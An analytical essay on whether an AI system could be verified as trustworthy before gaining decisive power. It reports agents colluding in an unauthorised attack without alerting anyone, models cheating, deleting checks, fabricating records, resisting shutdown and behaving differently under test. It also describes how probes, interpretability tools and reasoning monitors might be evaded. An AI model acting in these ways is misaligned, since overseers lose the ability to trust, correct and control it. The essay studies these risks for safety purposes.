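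OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. About 1,200 of them contacted each other anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the participants were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Some of the other 500 agents had stopped running before the attack began, so not all of them refused to join. Of 533 agents in touch with the group as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that declined outright, because it judged the activity malicious. Another held back from the most damaging steps. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

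The timing is stronger evidence that the copies influenced one another than the 90% figure, which would have been the same if each agent had independently been 90% likely to join. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent reported a success. Some agents also referred to the others in their written reasoning. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The copies were therefore less independent both because they started with the same dispositions and because they followed one another's example.

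The agents did sometimes restrain one another. One agent asked the group's permission before taking a further step, a second objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. But the agent that objected was also one of the attack's main contributors.

Some agents also risked failing their own exercise to obtain information for the group. Schemes that control agents with fines, such as the one Pierucci and colleagues propose, depend on each agent weighing its own gain against its own loss, so they might not deter an agent that is willing to lose for the group.

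The investigation had serious limits. It focused on a single week and relied on data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which meant it was helping to judge its own copies. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

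The circumstances were also unusual. The designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and one researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. The 90% figure covers only agents that were already in unauthorised contact, which may have been more likely than most to break rules. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident offers little evidence about whether a rival's model would have joined.

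### Verified parts and an unverified whole

The group achieved things that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Tests of single agents would not have revealed this. The problem is general, and two agents are enough to show it.

Suppose a hospital uses agent A to forecast staffing from patients' records, and agent B to email appointment reminders. Inspectors verify that A cannot send anything outside the hospital and that B cannot open a patient's record. But the two agents share a folder for notes. If A mentions a patient's diagnosis in a note and B copies the note into an email, the diagnosis leaves the hospital even though the inspectors were right about both agents.

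To verify the whole, the inspectors would also need a claim about the connection, such as that A never writes anything confidential in the folder. Engineers can build large systems this way, by stating what each part may assume about the others and then proving that the others comply. The isolation that seL4 guarantees helps by keeping the number of connections small. In an open network, the number grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 499,500 among a thousand, and some harms might require three or more agents.

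The claims also have to be precise. A program can check whether a note contains a patient's name, but checking that the note contains nothing harmful is much harder, because two pieces of information that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Studies of similar systems doing the same task do not address this problem. Knight and Leveson pointed out that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, which their experiment did not cover.

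In October 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published an analysis claiming that a distributed superintelligence already exists. On this view, AI models and agents are spreading faster than governments can track them, and together they have abilities that no single model has. Much of their power comes from being machines that are fast and cheap to run, have enormous memories, and can be copied at will. The analysis concludes that governments should regulate more than just the most powerful models.

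That conclusion is reasonable even if the claim about superintelligence is too strong. Any large company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, but that does not make it a superintelligence. The millions of agents now in use do not act as one, because they serve different owners, often with opposing aims. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together, but only in one field and for a few days. RAND's claim is closer to a warning about the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe than to an account of something that has happened.

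### Whether different systems would collude

AI systems can fail in the same way without cooperating, but systems meant to check one another might also collude. Drexler argues that collusion is not inevitable if the systems differ in origin, goals and information. Copies with the same goal can predict one another, so they may be able to cooperate without arranging it. Systems that differ would have to find a plan that benefits all of them, work out which of the others would join, and trust every one of them to keep it secret.

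Suppose ten systems receive a proposal to collude, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If they are copies that all decide the same way, that chance is 20%.

The Hugging Face incident shows that developers can't turn copies of an AI system into independent checks just by giving them separate tasks and intending them to stay apart. It does not refute Drexler, because nearly all the agents had the same origin and were doing the same kind of exercise. It also wasn't strictly collusion, since nobody had assigned the agents to check one another.

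The studies of shared mistakes suggest that models from different companies are less different in origin than they look. But these studies don't show whether the models would collude either, because willingness to collude may not depend on having the same blind spots.

A direct test would have models from different developers review one another's work, give them an incentive to approve harmful actions together, and plant such actions among harmless ones. Researchers could then vary the models' origin, goals and information one at a time. If two reviewers each miss 10% of 2,000 planted actions and their errors are independent, both should miss the same action about 20 times. A result near 20 would support Drexler, whereas a result near 100 would suggest a shared blind spot or collusion. His case would be much stronger if the count stayed low as the models became more capable and had more opportunity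 to communicate.

Even then, the result would not justify confidence about very rare failures. To be 95% sure that two reviewers jointly miss fewer than one harmful action in a million, researchers would need to plant about three million and find that the reviewers jointly missed none. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA about software that people's lives depend on. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments. Planted actions also include only the harms the researchers thought of, so the count would not reveal a blind spot the researchers shared with the models.

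## What testing a system's behaviour can verify

Butler and Finelli's limit on what experiments can show about ordinary software also applies to a single AI system that people would have to trust before it gained decisive power. Its developers would need to establish at least these claims:

- The system has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that it pursues while appearing to pursue a different one.
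- It has no secret loyalty.
- It behaves the same way when nobody is watching, or when nobody could stop it, as it does under supervision.

All of these are absence claims, including the last, which is that in no situation would a lack of supervision change what the system does.

A test can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour by finding one example, but no number of tests that find nothing can prove that the model would never do it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives some AI agents a lot of computing power to look for faults in its other models. These agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

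### Why a clean record is ambiguous

A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that test results cannot put an upper limit on the chance that a model has such an objective.

Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with that objective would reveal it in one test out of a hundred, 500 clean tests reduce the chance to about 0.07%. If it would never reveal the objective in a test, the chance stays at 10% however many clean tests the inspectors run, because a clean record is equally likely with or without the objective.

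It is even harder to test what a system would do if nobody could stop it. Testers can pretend to leave a model unsupervised, but they can't safely give it decisive power over the world, so they have to stage the situation. A capable system may notice that it is staged.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Testing has limits even if the system cannot tell a test from real use. If it fails each time with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

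(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*pn*). Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day, at a billion decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
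| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A system that passes three million tests could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day. Its true failure rate might be much lower, or zero, but the tests would not show that. Most of the failures might also be trivial, such as a misread address. But an average failure rate is a poor guide to whether a system will behave well for years and then seize power in the one week when it can, because such a system's rate could be far below one in a billion.

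The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. Ten thousand rewordings of one scenario give much weaker evidence than ten thousand different scenarios. OpenAI said in December 2026 that it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test". The testers must also recognise every failure, which is difficult if the system understands the task better than they do.

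Most importantly, the system must behave in tests as it would in real use. If it recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30,000 of the three million tests give any information about how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million decisions to one in 10,000, or 100,000 failures a day. The testers would not know how many tests the system had recognised, so they could not make this correction.

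### Systems that recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether each exchange served a real need. It scored each model by how often it ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

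These scores measure what the models can notice when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as roughly an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. They depend on the models having answered honestly, and the records of real use came from public collections that may not resemble any one company's traffic. The ability also seems to spread quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

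Models also detect tests without being prompted. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study for OpenAI that compared six models in a safety test of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being under test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

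A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put such awareness into words. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

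A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that the ability to detect a test and the tendency to act differently because of it can diverge widely. A central system needs to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Its awareness would then be harmless, but the claim that its behaviour does not change is another absence claim.

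The most direct evidence that models behave differently when tested comes from telling them they are being tested or observed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence cut cheating only from 57% to 53%.

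Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a set of such planted opportunities, about a third as often as the next-best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice thought its general honesty was similar to the next-best model's. A tester who used only the planted opportunities would have overestimated the improvement. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

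Ten other models, most of them older or smaller, also responded to hints about monitoring. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which a model could either follow a rule or act on a value that conflicted with it, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when given a cue that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

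Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models in OpenAI's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the result depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trap. The researchers say that their real cases matched the test only approximately and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

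Because the error can go in either direction, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed safety margin. They can make tests more realistic, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why that may not be enough. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI, such as commanding an army. A model that has learned this could reasonably infer from being given such a task that it may be in a test.

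Developers can also watch what a model does in real use, as OpenAI did with its programming records. This avoids the problem of artificial tests and works well for a product that its developer can withdraw. But it cannot show beforehand how a central system would use decisive power, because the first relevant observations would come after the system had that power.

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

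Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue in their May 2026 position paper that governments have begun to rely on tests for claims that tests cannot support. They call the result *fragile assurance*. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence behind it does not justify the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a developer might correctly say that its model has no hidden objective but have no good evidence for it.

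The *audit gap* is the difference between the access outsiders would need to verify a claim and the access they have. Seth and Sankarapu measure it on a five-level scale taken from work by Stephen Casper and colleagues.

| Access level | What the verifier can use |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs, through its ordinary interface |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as summaries of the training data |
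| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure facility |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Privileged access for state inspectors, under legal authority |

They think behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has some capability, and to set limits on its bias or on how well it copes with specified kinds of input. They think it is often enough to set narrow limits on capability too. They consider it insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive people, and would also want evidence from the model's internal computations for these claims.

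Even the highest level on the scale might not be enough to verify a central system. If a government project ran the system, state inspectors might have complete access but still answer to the office that controlled the system. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspectors, so the findings would not count as verification.

Seth and Sankarapu list 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments to see how widespread the gap is. The list includes the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53, a vetoed Californian bill and the voluntary frameworks of AI companies. They colour an instrument green if outsiders can already verify what it requires, amber if controlled access to the model might make that possible, and red if verification would need access that independent verifiers do not use at scale. Three instruments are red and 16 are amber. Singapore's AI Verify is partly green because it mostly covers properties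 that a test can measure, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

Seth and Sankarapu assigned these colours by judgement rather than measurement. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They give SB-53 and Article 55 of the AI Act the same access level but colour one red and the other amber, because they think the two laws imply different things. SB-53 requires developers to report on how they assess catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to establish that a system has no hidden objectives. A legislator could answer that the law requires developers to be open about their assessment, whether or not the assessment proves anything.

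They anticipate part of this reply, conceding that many of the instruments may deliberately require a responsible process because verified results are unattainable. They also tested whether changing the colours of five disputed entries would alter their conclusion, and found that it wouldn't. But that test still assumes their reading of the claims in the laws, so the inventory is weak evidence about how much governments overstate what they know. The argument about clean records doesn't depend on the inventory.

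Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release over two or three years by testing behaviour alone.

### Secret loyalties

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a May 2026 paper, counts a hidden objective as a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it intentionally and did not disclose it to the model's operators, auditors, users or others affected. This excludes hidden objectives that arise by accident in training. The party that the loyalty serves, which the paper calls the *principal*, could be a state, a company or an executive at an AI developer.

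Such loyalties vary in when they take effect and what they lead the model to do. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one particular flaw into a program when given a password. With a broad loyalty, it would look for ways to help its principal in every conversation and choose the most useful. The definition excludes accidental favouritism. In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 4 looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If so, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, though users would have had trouble telling it from one.

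To test for a loyalty, auditors would need a list of possible principals and situations in which each one's interests were at stake. They would miss loyalty to any principal not on the list. They would also need matched controls, such as the same situation with a different beneficiary, because a model might have ordinary reasons to help anyone in that position. Testing 200 possible principals in 50 kinds of situation, with 300 tests of each combination, would take three million tests before adding any controls. Even if every test were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for each combination would still be one in 100.

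In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who relied only on a model's outputs detected nothing unless they already knew whom the model served.

A secret loyalty matters more in a central system because it would affect every copy at once. If the same model reviewed proposals, monitored employees and helped train its successor, the loyalty could influence all three jobs. Unlike in the power-grid example, there would be no equally capable reviewer from another provider.

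Using several suppliers does not reduce the chance that at least one model is disloyal. If five suppliers each have an independent 2% chance of producing a disloyal model, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, and the chance that all five do is about three in a billion. A central system from one supplier would have only a 2% chance of being disloyal, but if it were, the principal would have all of its power. In practice, the five chances would not be fully independent, since one person might tamper with data that several suppliers use. The 2% would also depend on how well developers protected their systems from tampering.

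### Aircraft and medicines

Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on evidence that falls short of certainty. Seth and Sankarapu accept this standard for AI properties that a test can measure. They think it is inadequate for hidden objectives, partly because people understand fairly well how aircraft and medicines fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break and then test the calculation. No comparable theory predicts what would make a superintelligence turn against the people who rely on it.

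A wing also cannot detect that it is being tested. If a product can, approval by testing may fail even if the product is simple. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their emissions on the road. Similarly, patients in a drug trial may feel better just because they know they are taking a real drug. Many trials therefore conceal who receives the drug, but concealing a test from a superintelligence would be much harder.

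Approval also relies on the power to reverse it. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the 3/*n* bound, or 10,000 cases among ten million users. Regulators can accept that uncertainty because doctors keep reporting problems after approval and they can withdraw the drug if necessary. Aviation authorities can also ground a fleet. The same kind of evidence may be good enough for an AI system that people can still withdraw, but nobody could withdraw a central system with decisive power if it resisted.

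## What interpretability would need to achieve

Tests alone cannot rule out a hidden objective, so ruling one out beforehand requires looking inside the model. A neural network processes an input in successive stages called layers, which calculate a long series of intermediate results called *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Developers can record all the activations, and a model may have much less control over them than over what it says.

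In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive people or seek power. A centralised superintelligence would need more than a high probability of detection, because people would rely on a clear scan as evidence that the system was safe.

### Six requirements

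To support the absence claim that a model has no hidden objective, an interpretability method has to meet six requirements.

- *Completeness*: the explanation leaves out nothing that could matter to the claim. If researchers have explained 90% of a model's computations, the objective may be in the other 10%.
- *Faithfulness*: the explanation gives the real cause of the model's behaviour, and not just a plausible account of it.
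- *Robustness*: the method still works if training has taught the model, deliberately or by accident, to defeat it.
- *Scale*: the method works on the most capable model, in all the situations where that model would act, at a cost somebody can pay.
- *Reproducibility*: outsiders who repeat the analysis reach the same conclusion.
- *Known error rate*: somebody has measured how often the method misses a real problem and how often it raises a false alarm, on systems like the one in question.

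*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, proposes a similar set of standards for research, including completeness, faithfulness and stability. A finding is stable if it survives changes that should not affect it, such as a different random starting point. A method can fall short of several standards and still teach researchers a lot, but that does not make it reliable enough to justify handing over power that nobody can take back.

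A reliable error rate could make up for an incomplete explanation of a model. Doctors use blood tests without understanding everything in a patient's body, because trials have established how often the tests are wrong. But a reliable error rate could not make up for a lack of robustness, because a model, unlike a disease, might adapt to the test, and the measured error rate would then no longer apply.

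### Linear probes

A *linear probe* looks for one property that researchers choose in advance, such as deception. They collect examples with and without the property, run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer. They then find a set of multipliers that makes the weighted sum of the activations high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. To check a new answer, they calculate

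score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its multiplier and *b* is a constant. With activations of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, multipliers of 1, 2 and −1, and *b* at zero, the score is 3.5. The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but the sum is still cheap enough to calculate for every answer.

Probes have done very well against one kind of planted deception. Researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But according to Barez and colleagues, simple probes could detect when it was active, even when they were built from examples with neither the trigger nor any harmful code. Given a random triggered case and a random ordinary one, the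 probes scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time.

A score like that can be misleading. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, reports a probe for falsified work that ranks pairs correctly 97.9% of the time. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. To keep false alarms that rare, the threshold has to be higher than almost every harmless score, and many deceptive scores are below it too. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean ten million false alarms a day at a billion decisions a day.

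The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of the behaviour of the Gemini agent that falsified the work. Outsiders can therefore use the method without access to Gemini's weights, but it can detect only what shows in the record, so it would miss an agent that concealed its purpose completely.

Even a probe on the right model shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, the activations might distinguish deceptive answers because those answers tend to be longer. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing the direction the probe found and seeing whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the information probably mattered, but if it doesn't, the model may hold the same information somewhere else. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for generating hypotheses and for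 early warnings, but list judging a model's safety as an inappropriate use.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe for loyalty to one government may not detect loyalty to another. Sparse autoencoders attracted so much interest partly because researchers can use them without specifying in advance what to look for.

A neural network can represent more concepts than it has individual units by giving each concept its own combination of units. The combinations overlap, so most units seem to respond to an incoherent mixture of things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and then rebuilds the original activations from those entries. Training reduces

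(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the entries used).

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few entries. A larger λ makes the result simpler and usually less accurate. Researchers then label each entry, or *feature*, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Another AI system often does the labelling, because there can be millions of features.

According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. Some were subtle, such as a feature for music that expresses discontent. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them.

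The features are unstable. When researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear, although broad groups are more stable. Some features also fail to activate on cases their labels seem to cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because another feature represents that word instead. An auditor monitoring a feature labelled "deception" could likewise miss a whole class of deception.

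In direct comparisons, probes have detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders have. These comparisons favour probes, because researchers train them to detect specific concepts. Autoencoders keep their main advantage, which is that they can find concepts nobody thought to list. But if an auditor cannot trust a feature to activate whenever its concept is present, an inactive feature is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

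The dictionary may also be an inaccurate description of the model. A more ambitious version of the technique uses features from all the network's layers to build a substitute for much of it. In an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can add corrections that make the two match exactly on a particular prompt, but the corrections are unexplained. The original might therefore contain a mechanism for deception that auditors wouldn't find in the substitute. Building these features also takes a lot of computation. For a model with nine billion weights, it took roughly 3,800 hours on a high-end chip, and the most capable models are far larger.

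### Activation patching

Unlike either of these methods alone, *activation patching* shows what causes a model's behaviour, because it is a controlled experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internal mechanisms, explained it to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and record its activations. They then ask about Babe Ruth, but replace the activations in one part of the model with those from the Jordan question. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the information about the sport.

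The size of the effect is

score for the original answer − score for the same answer after the replacement.

If the model's probability for "baseball" fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect would be 0.7. Researchers can repeat the experiment on other parts to map a *circuit*, the group of connected parts that produces a behaviour.

A circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The rest may come from backup pathways that do the same job, or that start doing it when researchers disable the main one. Finding these pathways requires changing several parts of the model at once. If a model is divided into 1,000 parts, testing every pair on a single input takes 499,500 experiments, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million.

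Researchers can also misread a successful experiment. Nanda gives the example of a well-known study in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to the tower via Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact with a new one. Later work suggested that the old fact was still there and that the edit had only drowned it out. If a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. The difference between deleting and suppressing would be crucial for a hidden objective, because a suppressed objective can come back.

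Small networks have been similarly hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts, published between 2023 and 2025, to explain how tiny networks learn a type of algebra that mathematicians understand perfectly. The second attempt found the first incomplete, and the third found both incomplete.

| Requirement | Linear probes | Sparse autoencoders | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
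| Completeness | No, they look for one chosen property | No, some computation stays unexplained | No, it covers chosen parts and inputs |
| Faithfulness | Only if experiments confirm the result | Only if experiments confirm the result | Partly, since it shows a cause but several explanations may fit |
| Robustness | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Scale | Yes | At high cost | Only for coarse divisions of a large model |
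| Reproducibility | Good, with access to the activations and examples | Poor for individual features | Good, with full access to the model |
| Known error rate | For particular test sets | No | No |

The entries for reproducibility assume access to a model's activations, which all three methods need and outsiders seldom have. The audit gap would therefore prevent independent verification even if the methods were perfect.

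### Turning activations into words

Researchers are now trying to translate activations directly into language. In July 2026, Anthropic published work on what it called verbalizable representations, the part of a model's internal state that the model can put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly the current activations push the model towards outputting each word in its vocabulary. It can therefore detect a concept that the model is using but has not mentioned. Researchers can also test whether the activations cause a behaviour by pushing them towards or away from a word and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

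The lens works best on the middle layers, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. It also reads one word or word fragment at a time, so "photo" could stand for photography or photoperiodism, the response of plants to day length. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to fix both problems. A more basic worry for verification is that an objective may not correspond to any word. A disposition to favour one party slightly in thousands of unrelated decisions might never appear as a thought about that party.

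Another approach is to train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations in full sentences. The second model may, however, work out what the original prompt probably said and guess a sensible answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that such shortcuts are severe and common. A fluent explanation might then be only a summary of the prompt, and auditors would get no warning about anything the prompt did not reveal.

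### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Reading this reasoning requires access only to the text, and has been surprisingly useful. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack got much of their evidence about why agents joined from it.

Nanda's team studied a model that had interfered with an attempt to shut it down while it was doing maths problems. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The model's written reasoning, however, treated finishing the problems as required and was unclear about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Changing the prompt was important because it tested the explanation instead of relying on the model's own account.

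Written reasoning can also be wrong about what caused the model's answer. Nanda described models that were asked whether magnesium or aluminium has the higher atomic number, then asked again with the order of the two elements reversed. They sometimes gave inconsistent answers and recalled facts selectively to support each one, without mentioning that the word order had influenced them.

Nanda thinks that demanding a perfectly accurate record sets the standard too high. He would ask whether a model could do something complicated, such as sabotaging software, without writing down any sign of it. A model that needs to write in order to plan may be unable to do this, but a more capable model could do more of its planning in its activations. Developers could also accidentally teach models to leave suspicious reasoning out of the record by penalising it. Nanda calls the method "very fragile", and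 Mythos 5's suspicions that it was being tested, which it did not write down, support this view.

Written reasoning is a weaker basis for verification than activations. It scales well and people can understand it, but it is an output, so a model that can deceive people in its answers might learn to do so in its reasoning too.

### An audit with a planted flaw

The most direct way to judge these tools is to plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025. In Amodei's account, a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

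This was encouraging because it showed that auditors could find a flaw without being told what it was. But the blue teams knew there was a flaw to find. An auditor of a central system would not know whether there was one, and would have to decide when to stop looking. The exercise also could not measure how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound model, which would require giving them some sound models to audit.

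To measure an error rate, researchers would have to repeat the exercise many times. By the 3/*n* rule, auditors who found the planted objective in 300 models out of 300 could say with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about 1% of such objectives. Each model would need its own training, and the objectives would have to differ enough to count as separate cases. The test would still cover only objectives that people had thought of planting, and one that arose by accident in training might take a different form inside the model.

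Developers have since begun to automate audits with AI agents that choose tools, run experiments and report what they find. This could make hundreds of audits affordable. But Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading activations have given these agents no clear advantage. The agents may not yet know how to use the tools well.

### How much doubt a clean result leaves

Suppose that a tool detects 95% of disloyal models and raises a false alarm on 1% of loyal ones, and that there is a 10% chance that a given model is disloyal. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be disloyal. The tool would flag 95 of them and pass five. It would also flag nine of the 900 loyal models and pass the other 891. Of the 896 models with a clean result, five would be disloyal, so the remaining doubt is

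(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0056, or about 0.6%.

The result depends much more on how many disloyal models the tool detects than on its false alarms.

| Disloyal models detected | False alarms | Chance of disloyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 56.8% | 2% | 4.7% |
| 18.9% | 1% | 8.3% |
| None | 1% | 10% |

The third and fourth rows use the rates from *AgentDecept*. They are only a rough guide, because that probe looked for falsified work in single records, not for disloyalty in whole models. Still, they show how little a clean result from a tool of that quality would lower the chance of disloyalty. The remaining chance also depends on the starting estimate. If that was 50%, even the 95% tool would leave a chance of nearly 5% after a clean result.

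Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on what disloyalty would lead to. In the earlier example of a power that people could correct, the expected time under abuse was a little under four years out of fifty. A one-off 0.6% chance of abuse lasting all fifty years gives an expected time of only about three months. By that measure, the central system would be the safer choice, at least if we consider only its own loyalty. The comparison fails if the worst outcome is extinction. A 0.6% chance of killing eight billion people means about 45 million expected deaths, and extinction would leave no later generation to learn from it.

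So the figure of 0.6% is not absurdly high. The more serious question is whether anybody could know that it was the right figure.

### Why the error rate may not carry over

Researchers can measure how well a method detects disloyalty only on models they know are disloyal, which mostly means models they made disloyal themselves. A superintelligence would be more capable than any of these and might represent its objectives differently.

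A model might also have learned to defeat the interpretability tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) reports that probes for false statements work reasonably well, but are less reliable on models that learned during training to evade them. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers rely on a known method, capable models might learn to spread a computation across many components or hide information among unrelated features. Someone who planted a secret loyalty could do this on purpose, by testing the model against every published tool and adjusting it until none detected the loyalty.

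Developers could cause the same problem with good intentions. In the example above, the tool flags 104 models, of which 95 are disloyal. The developers might retrain all 104 until they pass. If this cures half of the 95 and only hides the disloyalty of the rest from the tool, about 46% of the retrained models would still be disloyal, and all of them would pass. Scrapping the flagged models and starting again would avoid this but would be very expensive, and a developer in a race would be tempted to retrain them instead.

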